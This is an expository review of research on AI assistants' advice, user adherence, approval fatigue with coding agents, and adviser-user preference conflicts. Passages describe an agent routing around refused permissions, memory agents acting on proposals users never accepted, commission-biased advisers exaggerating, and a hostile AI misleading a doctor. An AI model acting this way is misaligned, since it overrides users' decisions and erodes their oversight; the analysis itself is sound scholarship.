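An assistant usually has to learn a new user's adherence, meaning how likely she is to follow advice, from her behaviour. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, let adherence vary with the state and the action advised. In their simpler setting, the assistant knows the task and what the user does when she rejects advice, but not her adherence. It starts by assuming that she will follow all advice, and lowers its estimates as she refuses. This optimism leads it to try advice before it knows whether she will follow it. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which it gives clearly inferior advice, and this limit is lower than those known for general-purpose learning methods.

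Those rounds are the dangerous ones for the user. An assistant that starts by assuming full adherence tells the traveller to go to the island until enough refusals have lowered its estimate of adherence below 0.5.

Starting with a low estimate avoids this but can leave the assistant stuck with that estimate. If it recommends the promenade and she takes the promenade, it can't tell whether she listened or did what she always does. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out this difficulty. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, estimate adherence as the share of steps on which the user implements the recommendation. To tell the two cases apart, they have to assume that the assistant knows the user's fallback policy and that this policy always picks the same action in the same state. Even then, a cautious assistant could keep a traveller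 with an adherence of 0.9 on the promenade indefinitely, where she would get 0.5 each time instead of an average of 0.86.

Advice can also change adherence. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models patients who receive a daily treatment recommendation from an app. Each recommendation can burden the patient and make the next one less likely to succeed, while following one can either tire her or build her confidence. The model represents these effects with a single number, her engagement. An assistant that plans ahead may ask less of her today to keep her engaged next week.

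### When to say nothing

Chen and colleagues give the assistant an extra option, called "defer", in which it stays silent and the user acts on her own. In their model, a user who refuses advice does something other than the advised action. Advice can therefore backfire by making the user less likely to take the action it recommends. Suppose a traveller would cross the causeway 50% of the time if nobody mentioned it, but only 30% of the time if the assistant recommended crossing.

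Constant advice is also annoying, so Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty β from the assistant's reward each time it speaks. They prove that such an assistant speaks only when doing so could improve the outcome by at least β, compared with staying silent for the rest of the task. Users who find it hard to choose a penalty can set a limit instead, such as five pieces of advice per game. Chen and colleagues also designed a method for the harder setting in which the assistant knows neither the task nor the user at the start. The method explores once and can then produce near-optimal advice for any penalty or limit.

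They tested the method on a small version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a player steers a bird across a 7-by-20 grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. The first stretch has mostly stars, the second has mostly walls, and the third has both. One simulated player always went for the nearest stars, and another only avoided walls. Both followed advice 90% of the time, or 70% when it told them to climb steeply. With a penalty of 0.3, the assistant gave the star collector almost no advice in the first stretch and gave the wall avoider little in the second.

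The assistant was silent there because the players were already doing well. It would also be silent with a player who does badly but hardly ever listens, since the advice would rarely be worth the penalty. That is efficient, but someone who badly needs help may get no advice.

*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) uses a simpler rule. A phone or wearable device recommends an action, such as ten minutes in the shade, only if a worker's health has dropped by more than a set threshold, and even then only some of the time. The worker's trust determines how likely he is to comply.

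The assistant can also recommend a worse option that the user is more likely to accept. *When Suboptimal Rules* (2015), by Elmalech and colleagues, argues for this in tasks where people have trouble recognising the best option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best option is worth 10 and a user accepts it 30% of the time, while a more familiar one is worth 7 and she accepts it 80% of the time. If she rejects the recommendation, she gets an option worth 4. Recommending the best option gives her 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 on average, and recommending the familiar one gives her 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4. She does better on average with the familiar recommendation, but she asked for advice and never hears about the option the assistant considers best. A user who would have accepted that option after a short explanation ends up worse off.

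### Adapting to an unknown user

Dieckow and Murena's remedy for the walk is to plan for the user as she is. If the assistant knows her adherence and her fallback policy, they prove that in every state

value without help ≤ value with adjusted advice ≤ best possible value.

For a user it doesn't know, the assistant keeps a belief over both and revises it by Bayes' rule. After advice *a*, it expects to see her take action *b* with probability

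α × [1 if *b* = *a*, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) × π(*b*),

where π is again her fallback policy. Say the assistant knows that the traveller's habit is the promenade, and thinks her adherence is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. It recommends the island and she takes the promenade. A refusal had a probability of 80% if her adherence is 0.2 and 20% if it is 0.8, so the assistant is now 80% sure that she rarely listens.

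The assistant chooses its next suggestion by drawing several possible users from its belief about who the user is, working out the best advice for each, and picking one of the results at random. There is therefore about a one in five chance that it would recommend the island on her next walk. This method is equivalent to Thompson sampling, which De Peuter and Kaski decided against. Unlike their assistant, this one doesn't choose suggestions to learn about her from her replies.

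In Dieckow and Murena's grid world, the user gets 1 point for reaching the target and loses 0.01 for each step. They first gave the assistant full knowledge of the user and tried 20 random sets of likes and dislikes for the landmarks. With adjusted advice, the user scored higher on average and more consistently than with ordinary optimal advice, especially when adherence was low.

They then tested an assistant that had to learn about the user. They had designed the map to include zones that strongly repelled her. At adherence levels up to 0.3, the assistant did significantly better than ordinary optimal advice and about as well as an assistant that knew her from the start. When the user moved at random, which its model didn't cover, the assistant did about as well as ordinary advice.

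The walk shows why overestimating the user's adherence did the most damage on the grid. An assistant that assumes an adherence of 0.9 advises the traveller to go to the island, whatever her real adherence is. If the assistant underestimates her adherence, she only misses out on a possible improvement.

In a final experiment, the user became less willing to accept advice over time, and the assistant could choose to suggest nothing. It saved its suggestions for the critical states. This is sensible, but nobody has yet seen it work outside a toy grid. All the users were simulated, and the method may have to compute a new plan at every step, which would be slow in a larger task. Dieckow and Murena acknowledge both limits and call for tests with people.

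### The assistant always has the right goal

None of these models includes a mistake about what the user wants. After their examples, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume that the recommendations are optimal for the true rewards. Faros and colleagues state that the algorithm and the person share the same objective. Dieckow and Murena give the assistant the task's reward function, and Chen and colleagues either do the same or let it observe the reward after every step. The traveller who ends up on the mudflat has an assistant with zero misalignment in Everitt and Hutter's terms.

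The guarantee that she does no worse than she would alone therefore holds only by the assistant's own measure. Suppose the assistant values the lighthouse at 1, but it is worth only 0.4 to her because it has 200 steps and she has a bad knee. At an adherence of 0.8, the assistant recommends the island because it expects her to get a value of 0.74 there. She actually gets about 0.31, compared with 0.5 on the promenade.

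Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also conclude that increasing adherence is always worthwhile, since the best achievable return never falls as adherence rises. That is true when the assistant has the right goal. In the example with the bad knee, where it has the wrong one, an adherence of 0.4 would have led the assistant to recommend the promenade, and the user would have got 0.5. With an adherence of 1, she goes to the top of the lighthouse and gets 0.4. Getting people to follow more advice helps them if the assistant is right about their goals, but removes a safeguard if it is wrong.

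This mistake can happen even in the grid world. Dieckow and Murena call the user's attraction to landmarks a preference map, but the score counts only the target and the number of steps. If she avoids a landmark because she really dislikes it, an assistant that skilfully compensates for her avoidance is working against her.

De Peuter and Kaski's adviser, which has to infer the goal, would attribute the traveller's refusal of the island to her tastes or a bias. Dieckow and Murena's assistant concludes that she probably doesn't follow advice often. An assistant that is uncertain about both her tastes and how often she follows advice can't tell from one refusal which explains it. It could learn more by suggesting something it is sure she likes but wouldn't have thought of. If she turns that down too, she probably refused the island because she tends not to follow advice, rather than because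 she dislikes the lighthouse.

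## Proposals that are too hard to check

A third reason a user may refuse a proposal is that she can't judge it. The traveller may like lighthouses and be willing to take advice, but the assistant has sent her a new plan for the whole day, and she can't tell whether it is better than the one she has, so she keeps the old one. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu and colleagues study evaluability, meaning how easily a user can judge whether a proposal is good. Their assistant plans ahead much as De Peuter and Kaski's does, but it also has to learn how large a change each user can judge.

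### A small edit and a large one

Each proposal is a changed version of the current plan. If the user accepts it, it becomes the plan, and if she refuses, nothing changes. She accepts with probability

P(accept) = σ(κ [Δ*V* − ρ *g*(*d*)]),

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)). Here Δ*V* is how much better the new plan is by her own standards, and *d* is its distance from the current plan, for example the number of stops that differ. The function *g* turns distance into difficulty. In the main experiments it is *d*², so a change twice as large is four times as hard to check. The number ρ measures how much this difficulty puts her off, and κ measures how reliably she follows the balance of gain and difficulty.

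Suppose that κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, and each changed stop improves the day by 1 point. Changing one stop gains 1 point against a penalty of 0.5, so she accepts with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. Changing four stops at once gains 4 points, but the penalty is 0.5 × 16 = 8, so she accepts only 2% of the time. If the assistant can make four proposals, suggesting one change at a time gains her about 2.5 points on average, while proposing all four changes together each time gains her about 0.3.

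The penalty only lowers her chance of accepting. If she accepts the large change, she still gets all 4 points, so the whole loss comes from refusing good plans.

### Finding the largest change she can judge

To choose the right size of proposal, the assistant needs to learn the user's ρ. Zhu and colleagues measure how much one reply reveals about it with Fisher information, a standard measure of how strongly the chance of a reply depends on an unknown number. If *p* is the probability that she accepts, then

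information about ρ = κ² × *g*(*d*)² × *p*(1 − *p*).

With the same numbers as before, this gives:

| Stops changed | Gain | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

The assistant learns most about a user from a proposal that she will probably turn down. For example, a patient user (ρ = 0.25) accepts a single change 68% of the time and an impatient user (ρ = 0.75) accepts it 56% of the time, so the assistant learns little from the reply about which user it is advising. If the assistant proposes three changes, the patient user still accepts 68% of the time but the impatient user accepts only 2% of the time, so the reply is much better evidence of which user it is.

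Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative distance always lies where refusal is more likely than acceptance, as long as the difficulty eventually outgrows the gain. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) peaks when both replies are equally likely and is nearly flat around that peak, so a slightly larger proposal barely reduces it, while *g*(*d*)² is still increasing. An assistant that only tries to get its proposals accepted will therefore miss the ones that would teach it most about what she can judge. However, the result doesn't cover learning about her tastes, and she has to spend time on proposals she will probably refuse.

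### Two simulated tests

The first test used a map with a short path that split into four branches. The simulated user wanted to reach the end of one branch, but the assistant didn't know which. The assistant could make five proposals, each for any point on the map.

The short-sighted assistants, which considered only the next reply, kept proposing the end of a branch, six steps away. When checking was hard (ρ = 0.30), a user would accept this proposal 21% of the time if the branch was hers, and almost never if it wasn't. Zhu and colleagues' assistant looked two proposals ahead. It first proposed a point halfway along a branch, which a user would accept 67% of the time if the branch was hers, and proposed the end later. It succeeded in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for the best short-sighted assistant and 99% for one that knew the user perfectly. When checking was easy, the short-sighted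 assistants succeeded almost every time and looking ahead didn't help.

One result complicates this. Another assistant also planned two proposals ahead, but without considering what it would learn from the first reply. It succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Zhu and colleagues point out that the assistant learns from the real replies anyway, so in this task it had little need to anticipate them. But this doesn't explain why the assistant that did anticipate them did so much worse.

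The second test was meant to isolate the value of anticipation. The user valued one goal at 5 points and another at 4, and the assistant could make two proposals. She would readily accept either goal, so her reply to one would reveal little about which she preferred. A halfway point was worth 1 point to her if it led to her preferred goal and −3 if it led to the other. By the formula, she would accept the first 62% of the time and the second 3% of the time.

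The assistant that anticipated what it would learn always proposed a halfway point first, and reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of runs. The assistant that looked equally far ahead but didn't anticipate learning went straight for a goal, and reached the preferred one in 55.5%. The difference in points was small, 4.73 against 4.54, because the wrong goal was worth nearly as many points.

All these figures are averages over 200 random runs with simulated users who followed the acceptance formula.

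### When the default answer is yes

These simulated users are safe from bad proposals that they can't judge, because they refuse them. That safety comes from an assumption. Zhu and colleagues derive their formula from a theory in which people have a default reply that takes no effort and depart from it only as far as the stakes justify. In its general form,

P(accept) = σ(κ Δ*V* + λ),

where λ represents the default: positive if the effortless reply is yes, negative if it is no. Zhu and colleagues set λ to −κρ*g*(*d*), which is never positive. They cite research on people's attachment to the status quo, and describe the assumption as a modelling choice.

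A user who would accept 97% of proposals if she gave them no thought has a λ of about 3.5. With κ = 1, she accepts a proposal that leaves her 2 points worse off about 81% of the time. Zhu and colleagues' user with ρ = 0.5 accepts that proposal about once in 22,000 times if it is four steps away.

Some real users look more like the first. Claude Code is an AI coding agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and can ask permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

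Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, showed them one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal prompt. Only 13.6% refused it, with the share falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have felt that little was at stake, so people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product that prompts users less often.

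The off-switch game gives a rough idea of how much such approval helps. Suppose, with invented stakes, that 99 commands in 100 gain 1 point each and the other one loses 100. Running everything scores slightly below 0 on average, and a perfect judge would raise that to 0.99 points per command. A user who approves 97% of the safe commands and 86% of the dangerous ones raises it to only about 0.10. Although she can refuse any command, she gets roughly a tenth of the benefit a perfect judge would, before counting the time she spends reviewing.

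Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, a much higher rate than for its commands. This fits Zhu and colleagues' formula if a plan counts as a larger proposal than a command. But users may reject more plans because a plan explains what the agent intends to do, which makes it easier to judge.

A short proposal can also be hard to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents working with files, gives the example of a prompt asking for approval to run a setup script. The command is a few words long, but approving it allows everything in the script. Uninformative prompts like this played a part in 31 of the reports. Zhu and colleagues accept that the right measure of distance depends on the task. The number of changed words would be a very bad measure for a command.

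### What it costs to check

Even a user who checks everything pays for it in time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when a suggestion is worth that time. They studied GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly offered programmers a few lines of code in grey text as they typed. They calculated that Copilot should hide a suggestion if the chance that the programmer accepts it is below

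(time to check + time spent waiting) / (time to write the code after refusing − time to edit it after accepting).

If a programmer takes 5 seconds to check a suggestion, 10 to edit it and 30 to write the code without it, and the suggestion appears without delay, showing it saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 5/(30 − 10), or 25%. If checking takes 15 seconds, that threshold rises to 75%. Mozannar and colleagues found these times too hard to predict, so their method relies mainly on the chance of acceptance. Using records of 168,000 suggestions to 535 programmers, they showed that Copilot could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and that programmers would have rejected 95% of those hidden.

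So an assistant can protect the user's attention by withholding suggestions, much like the one that defers to the user in Flappy Bird. But the calculation treats acceptance as a sign that a suggestion helped. If a programmer accepts code without looking, checking takes no time, so the threshold drops to zero and every suggestion seems worth showing. Mozannar and colleagues also warn that using acceptance as the reward can make an assistant's suggestions worse, and could favour fragments over complete pieces of code.

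Researchers nevertheless score newer assistants partly on how often users accept their proposals. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests phone assistants that offer help without waiting for a request. An assistant does better the more of the user's goals it achieves and the more of its proposals the user accepts. A language model plays the user and is instructed to be strict and reject vague or mistaken proposals. Zhu and colleagues' users are safe under the same assumption, that users reject bad proposals. If the user said yes out of habit, a high acceptance rate would reveal much less about the assistant.

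### Trust, habit and fatigue

A user who has seen an assistant do well has a reason to check less, so approving more over time isn't necessarily a mistake. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to distinguish this kind of trust from habit. They looked at pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that take effect only if someone merges them. A pull request from an AI agent is therefore a form of advice.

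The data cover 400 people who made 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, mostly in the first half of 2025. The average approval rate rose from 27.9% over each person's first tenth of reviews to 42.4% over the last tenth, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller, and approval of human programmers' pull requests in the same projects went down, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

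Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, because reviewers with growing trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. That seems too strong. Trust is a good reason to inspect less, and better code gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Even the experienced reviewers withheld approval more often than they gave it, so their approval rate was far below 97%.

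*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from software practitioners' accounts that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, rather than growing trust. An assistant that learns from such approvals would learn the wrong preferences. For example, De Peuter and Kaski's adviser raises its estimate of the traveller's interest in art whenever she accepts a gallery. If she accepts because she is tired of being asked, the adviser raises an estimate that was already too high and suggests another gallery.

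Nor does care in one place carry over to another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as deleting files or reading passwords. Among the others it was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't, at 70% against 43%. (These are people's reports of their own habits, from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general.)

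More than half of the developers found large changes hard to review, and 69% agreed that nobody could review agents' code line by line as fast as it arrived. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without checking, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff helps because it gives people something concrete to check.

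### From approving each step to acting alone

Many users respond to the burden by turning the prompts off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Automatic approval also contributed to 80 of the 290 file reports.

The experienced users still supervised the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic sees as a sign of active monitoring. But unlike approving actions in advance, interrupting depends on the user noticing a mistake while the agent is working, and what it has already done may be harder to undo than a misplaced block in Minecraft.

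In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, users don't have to approve each action. A separate automated check reviews each one and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

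Cursor, another coding tool, has made a similar change. Only about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode interrupt the user even once.

In auto mode, the assistant goes ahead if the user does nothing, so it counts as automation by the test used for the traveller's bookings. On the evidence so far, auto mode probably prevents more dangerous commands than a tired user would. It is less clear whether it prevents harm from misaligned values. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% had stopped a risky or destructive command. An automated check is best suited to the second problem. For example, it could stop a booking assistant from sending the traveller's passport details to a stranger. It also compares actions with the user's request,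 but the traveller only asked for a day out, and a gallery ticket fits that request.

Refusing a single step may not stop the agent from pursuing the same goal either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several permission requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit they had tried to set. This persistence is useful if the user objected only to the method, but a user who objects to the goal has to refuse every method the agent can find.

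In Nathani and colleagues' system, the assistant can only read information until the user accepts a proposal. It then works by itself across all the apps in the task and reports back when it has finished or failed. The user judges one sentence about what the assistant will do, and her approval covers every action it takes to do it. This avoids a long series of prompts and probably lets her decide what she can judge best, but she no longer sees how the assistant carries out the proposal.

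### When saying nothing counts as yes

In conversation, people seldom give a clear answer at all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, searched a public collection of chatbot conversations for proposals about what the assistant itself would do next. They left out advice for the user to carry out. A language model found and sorted 395 such proposals by how the user responded:

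| User's response | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Went along with it without saying so | 41.3% |
| Neither acknowledged it nor built on it | 24.3% |
| Changed it | 21.5% |
| Explicitly accepted it | 7.3% |
| Rejected it | 3.5% |
| Accepted it within limits | 2.0% |

So implicit acceptance was more than five times as common as explicit acceptance. This is often harmless. If an assistant offers to register someone for in-person classes and she replies by asking for the schedule, she evidently wants to go ahead. But an assistant with a memory might wrongly conclude that she has told it to register her for every future course.

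Chen and colleagues tested this with invented conversation histories. In one, an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches, and the user changes the subject without answering. When another pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should ask before declining it. The researchers gave these histories to two personal agents with long-term memory, Hermes and OpenJarvis. The agents didn't store every unanswered proposal, but they recorded 86% to 100% of the stored ones as confirmed information or facts about the user. With one of the two language models tested, turning memory on made Hermes 14 percentage points more likely to act on a proposal the user had ignored.

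An adviser is supposed to change nothing until the user acts on its advice. Here the assistant makes a suggestion, the user does nothing, and the suggestion is later treated as her instruction. A user who refuses every bad proposal she notices would still be at risk, because she had no reason to think this one needed an answer.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to keep a record of who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The assistant checks the record before any action with consequences and, if the user never agreed to the arrangement, asks her first. With one combination of model and memory system, this cut the share of cases in which the assistant acted without authority from 44% to 8%. The reduction comes partly from asking for more confirmations, which the user may also approve without reading.

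## Advisers whose preferences differ from the user's

Reading proposals carefully helps the user only if she knows enough to judge them. Often she asks the assistant because it has information she lacks. She then has to decide how much to trust its advice, which depends on how much its preferences differ from hers. Economists studied this problem with lobbyists, consultants and financial advisers long before AI assistants existed.

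### Why a biased adviser becomes vague

Suppose the traveller has ten hours in a new city and asks the assistant how long to spend in its old town. As far as she knows, any length from 0 to 10 hours is equally likely to be best for her. The assistant knows the best length exactly, but its reward function always favours a visit one hour longer, perhaps because the shops there pay its developer a commission. She knows about this bias.

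If the right length for the visit to the old town is 3 hours and she takes the assistant's answers at face value, it answers 4 and gets the visit it prefers. If she expects this and subtracts an hour, it does better by answering 5. No rule for working out the exact right length from its answer can last, because under any such rule the assistant gains by answering as if the right length were an hour longer than it is.

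A vaguer answer can remain credible. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a biased adviser will in effect report only which interval the truth lies in. Here, the assistant recommends a short visit if the right length is under 3 hours and a long one otherwise. The user responds by staying for the middle of the range, which is 1.5 hours for "short" and 6.5 for "long". When the right length is 2 hours, the assistant would like her to stay for 3, but it can no longer exaggerate by just an hour. It answers honestly because 1.5 is closer to 3 than 6.5 is. When the right length is exactly 3 hours, it would like her to stay for 4, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5, so the boundary lies at 3.

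Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through the mathematics for a financial adviser who earns commission. Measure the visit on a scale from 0 to 1, so that one hour is 0.1. If *x* is the right length and *a* the actual one, the user loses (*a* − *x*)² and the adviser loses (*a* − *x* − *b*)², where *b* is the bias. Each interval has to be 4*b* longer than the one before it, so *n* intervals fit only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The user's expected loss is then

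1/(12*n*²) + *b*²(*n*² − 1)/3.

With a bias of 0.1, two intervals fit and she loses about 0.031. With no advice at all she would plan for 5 hours and lose 1/12, or about 0.083. If the bias were only half an hour, the assistant could use three intervals, with boundaries at 1 hour 20 minutes and 4 hours 40 minutes. From two and a half hours upwards, only one interval fits, and nothing the assistant says carries any information. (These figures assume that the two of them settle on the most informative arrangement possible. One in which she ignores everything it says is always stable too.)

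### What it costs to keep the decision

She could also let the assistant set the length of the visit. It would always choose an hour too long, so she would lose exactly *b*², or 0.010. That is about a third of what she loses by taking its advice and deciding for herself. She loses less because the assistant's choice, though always slightly wrong, uses everything it knows, while its vague advice leaves most of that out.

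The table gives her expected loss for four levels of bias. The last column is for an assistant that may choose any visit up to a maximum she sets in advance.

| Bias | She decides, with advice | Assistant decides | Assistant decides, up to a maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

The user does better by keeping the decision only when the assistant's bias exceeds about 0.289. When the bias is between 0.25 and 0.289, the assistant's advice is worthless to her, but she still does better by letting it decide than by guessing. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that handing over the decision is better unless the conflict of preferences is large compared with the user's uncertainty.

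This advantage disappears if she can change the assistant's choice afterwards. Suppose it books 4 hours. She works out that 3 was right and cuts the visit short, so next time it books 5 to allow for the cut, and its bookings now have the same problem as its advice. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the person who holds it worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. In the off-switch game, a free veto never hurt a rational user, but she knew what each proposal was worth and the assistant shared her goal.

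Automation with a maximum set in advance works better than either plain automation or advice. In this example, Ottaviani gives the best limit as 1 − *b*, a result from Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s. With a bias of three hours, the traveller lets the assistant choose any visit of up to seven hours and loses 0.054. Without the limit, automation would do worse than advice at that level of bias. To set the best limit, though, she has to know the size of the bias, and people seldom know that about an AI assistant.

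The case for handing over the decision also depends on where the adviser's knowledge comes from. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert chooses what to learn. If he will make the decision, he finds out only what he would like best. If he has to persuade someone who discounts self-serving advice, he may instead look for information that is equally useful to both of them, and in those cases advice works better than delegation.

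Changing how the adviser and user communicate can also help. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found in *Noisy talk* that for almost every level of bias, both sides can gain if messages occasionally get garbled. In an example they retell, a sender releases a carrier pigeon in only one of two situations, and the pigeon gets lost half the time. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether one was sent. If the pigeon were perfectly reliable, its absence would reveal as much as its arrival, and the sender would no longer be willing to communicate honestly. Blume and colleagues also cite a result by Krishna and Morgan that several rounds of conversation can nearly always improve on a single message, which is encouraging for chatbots because they can talk with users over several rounds.

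So far the user has fully corrected for the assistant's bias. Ottaviani also considers an audience in which some people follow advice exactly. The adviser can't tell who they are, so it exaggerates to everyone by *b*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who correct for the bias. If half of them do, the assistant adds two hours instead of one. The sceptical users subtract two hours and get exactly the right visit, but the trusting ones stay two hours too long and lose 0.040, four times as much as they would if everyone were trusting. Someone who approves proposals out of habit is in the same position, so having the final say doesn't protect them.

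### When a misaligned shortlist helps

An assistant's preferences may differ from the user's without the assistant having any strategy for getting its way. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that shows the options it ranks highest and lets the user pick one. Unlike the traveller asking about the old town, this user can judge the options for herself, though she makes mistakes.

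In the main example, a map program chooses two of three routes to show to a driver. She truly prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, but 10% of the time she mistakenly puts route 2 first. Without the program, she picks the best route 90% of the time. Unlike her, the program ranks route 3 second, so it shows her routes 1 and 3. She never confuses those two, so she picks the best route every time. If the program had ranked the routes as she truly does, it would have shown her routes 1 and 2, and she would still have been wrong 10% of the time.

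Song and colleagues then asked which disagreements help in general, when the assistant's ranking may also contain random errors. They compared two assistants whose rankings differ only in the order of two options. If those are the two options the user values least, she does better with the assistant that ranks them in the opposite order to hers. If one of them is her favourite, she always does worse with the assistant that ranks it below the other. When only her favourite has any value to her, the best assistant ranks it first and everything else in the reverse of her order.

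Most disagreements are less clear-cut, because a good runner-up on the list is more likely than a bad option to draw her away from her favourite, but she loses less if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her favourite is worth 10 points and the worst option 0. She mistakes the second-best option for her favourite 30% of the time, and the worst only 5% of the time. If the second-best is worth 4 points, she loses an average of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points when it is on the list and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 when the worst option is there instead, so the misaligned list is better. If the second-best is worth 9 points, she loses only 0.3 with it on the list, so the aligned list is better.

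The aligned list is also better for her when she can barely tell the options apart. If she picks the second-best option 50% of the time when it is listed, and the worst 45% of the time when it is listed, she loses an average of 3 points with a second-best worth 4 points and 4.5 points with the worst. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in two standard models of noisy ranking. Misalignment helps a reasonably accurate user when one option stands out and the disagreement is about options well below it. It hurts a very inaccurate user, and any user when the disagreement is about options close to the top.

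Song and colleagues conclude that designers perhaps shouldn't always personalise an assistant to its user, but their example is a better argument for modelling the user's mistakes than for tolerating wrong preferences in the assistant. Their aligned assistant does badly only because in their model it must show its own top choices. An assistant that shared the driver's preferences and knew about her mistakes would show her routes 1 and 3 on purpose, much as the assistants studied by Emmons and colleagues hid options to prevent errors.

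In the model, the user must also choose from the list, so if the map program leaves out route 1, the driver can't pick it, no matter how sure she is.

### One list for many users

A single assistant often serves people with conflicting preferences, so it can't share them all. Song and colleagues say the assistant achieves "uplift" if every type of user does better with it than alone.

An assistant can help every user in some simple cases. Suppose a city has four sights and each visitor values only her favourite. Some visitors love the gallery, some the harbour museum and some the lighthouse, but nobody loves the wax museum. A list of the first three helps everyone, because each visitor can still find her favourite and has one fewer option to confuse it with. If some visitors loved the wax museum, a list of three couldn't include every favourite, and no assistant could help every visitor.

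Uplift is also possible if the assistant is as accurate as a single type of user and agrees with her about every option that has any value to her, even if they disagree about the worthless ones. In general, however, working out whether any assistant could help everyone is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

Raising users' average benefit can leave some of them worse off than they would be without the assistant. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the assistant with the highest average benefit serves the 99%. A little randomness can fix this. If its list of options occasionally includes one that only the minority likes, those users will probably pick it, while most others will recognise that it isn't for them and ignore it. Song and colleagues proved that in some cases an assistant helps everyone only if its choices are slightly random,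 although the highest average benefit always comes from an assistant with no randomness.

They tested these ideas on about 5,000 people's real rankings of sushi, with menus of three kinds chosen from five. They simulated the diners' mistakes. Once diners were accurate enough, making them more accurate reduced the share who gained from any fixed menu, since people who choose well gain less from a shorter menu and lose more if their favourite isn't on it. At most levels of accuracy, the menu with the highest average benefit helped far fewer people than one based on the most common ranking.

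### When the assistant may be hostile

An adviser is harmless if the user knows that its preferences are the exact opposite of hers. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, she can then expect no more from its advice than from meaningless talk, so she loses nothing by ignoring it. The adviser is dangerous when she can't tell whether its preferences match hers or oppose them.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this danger using the example of a doctor who asks an AI which patients to treat. The doctor knows from past records that the treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient is worth +1 if the treatment works and −1 if it doesn't, and not treating is worth 0. Without the AI, the doctor does best by treating nobody.

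Now the doctor gives the AI one new fact about each patient, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The AI reports how this fact is related to the need for treatment. The best and worst cases both occur when the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. In the best case, the AI reports this truthfully and the doctor earns an average of 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This report matches the records, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The doctor treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and averages −0.6.

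An AI that chose the patients itself couldn't do worse than that, because treating everyone who doesn't need it also averages −0.6. The doctor makes every decision but can't tell good advice from bad, so having the final say doesn't limit the harm in the worst case.

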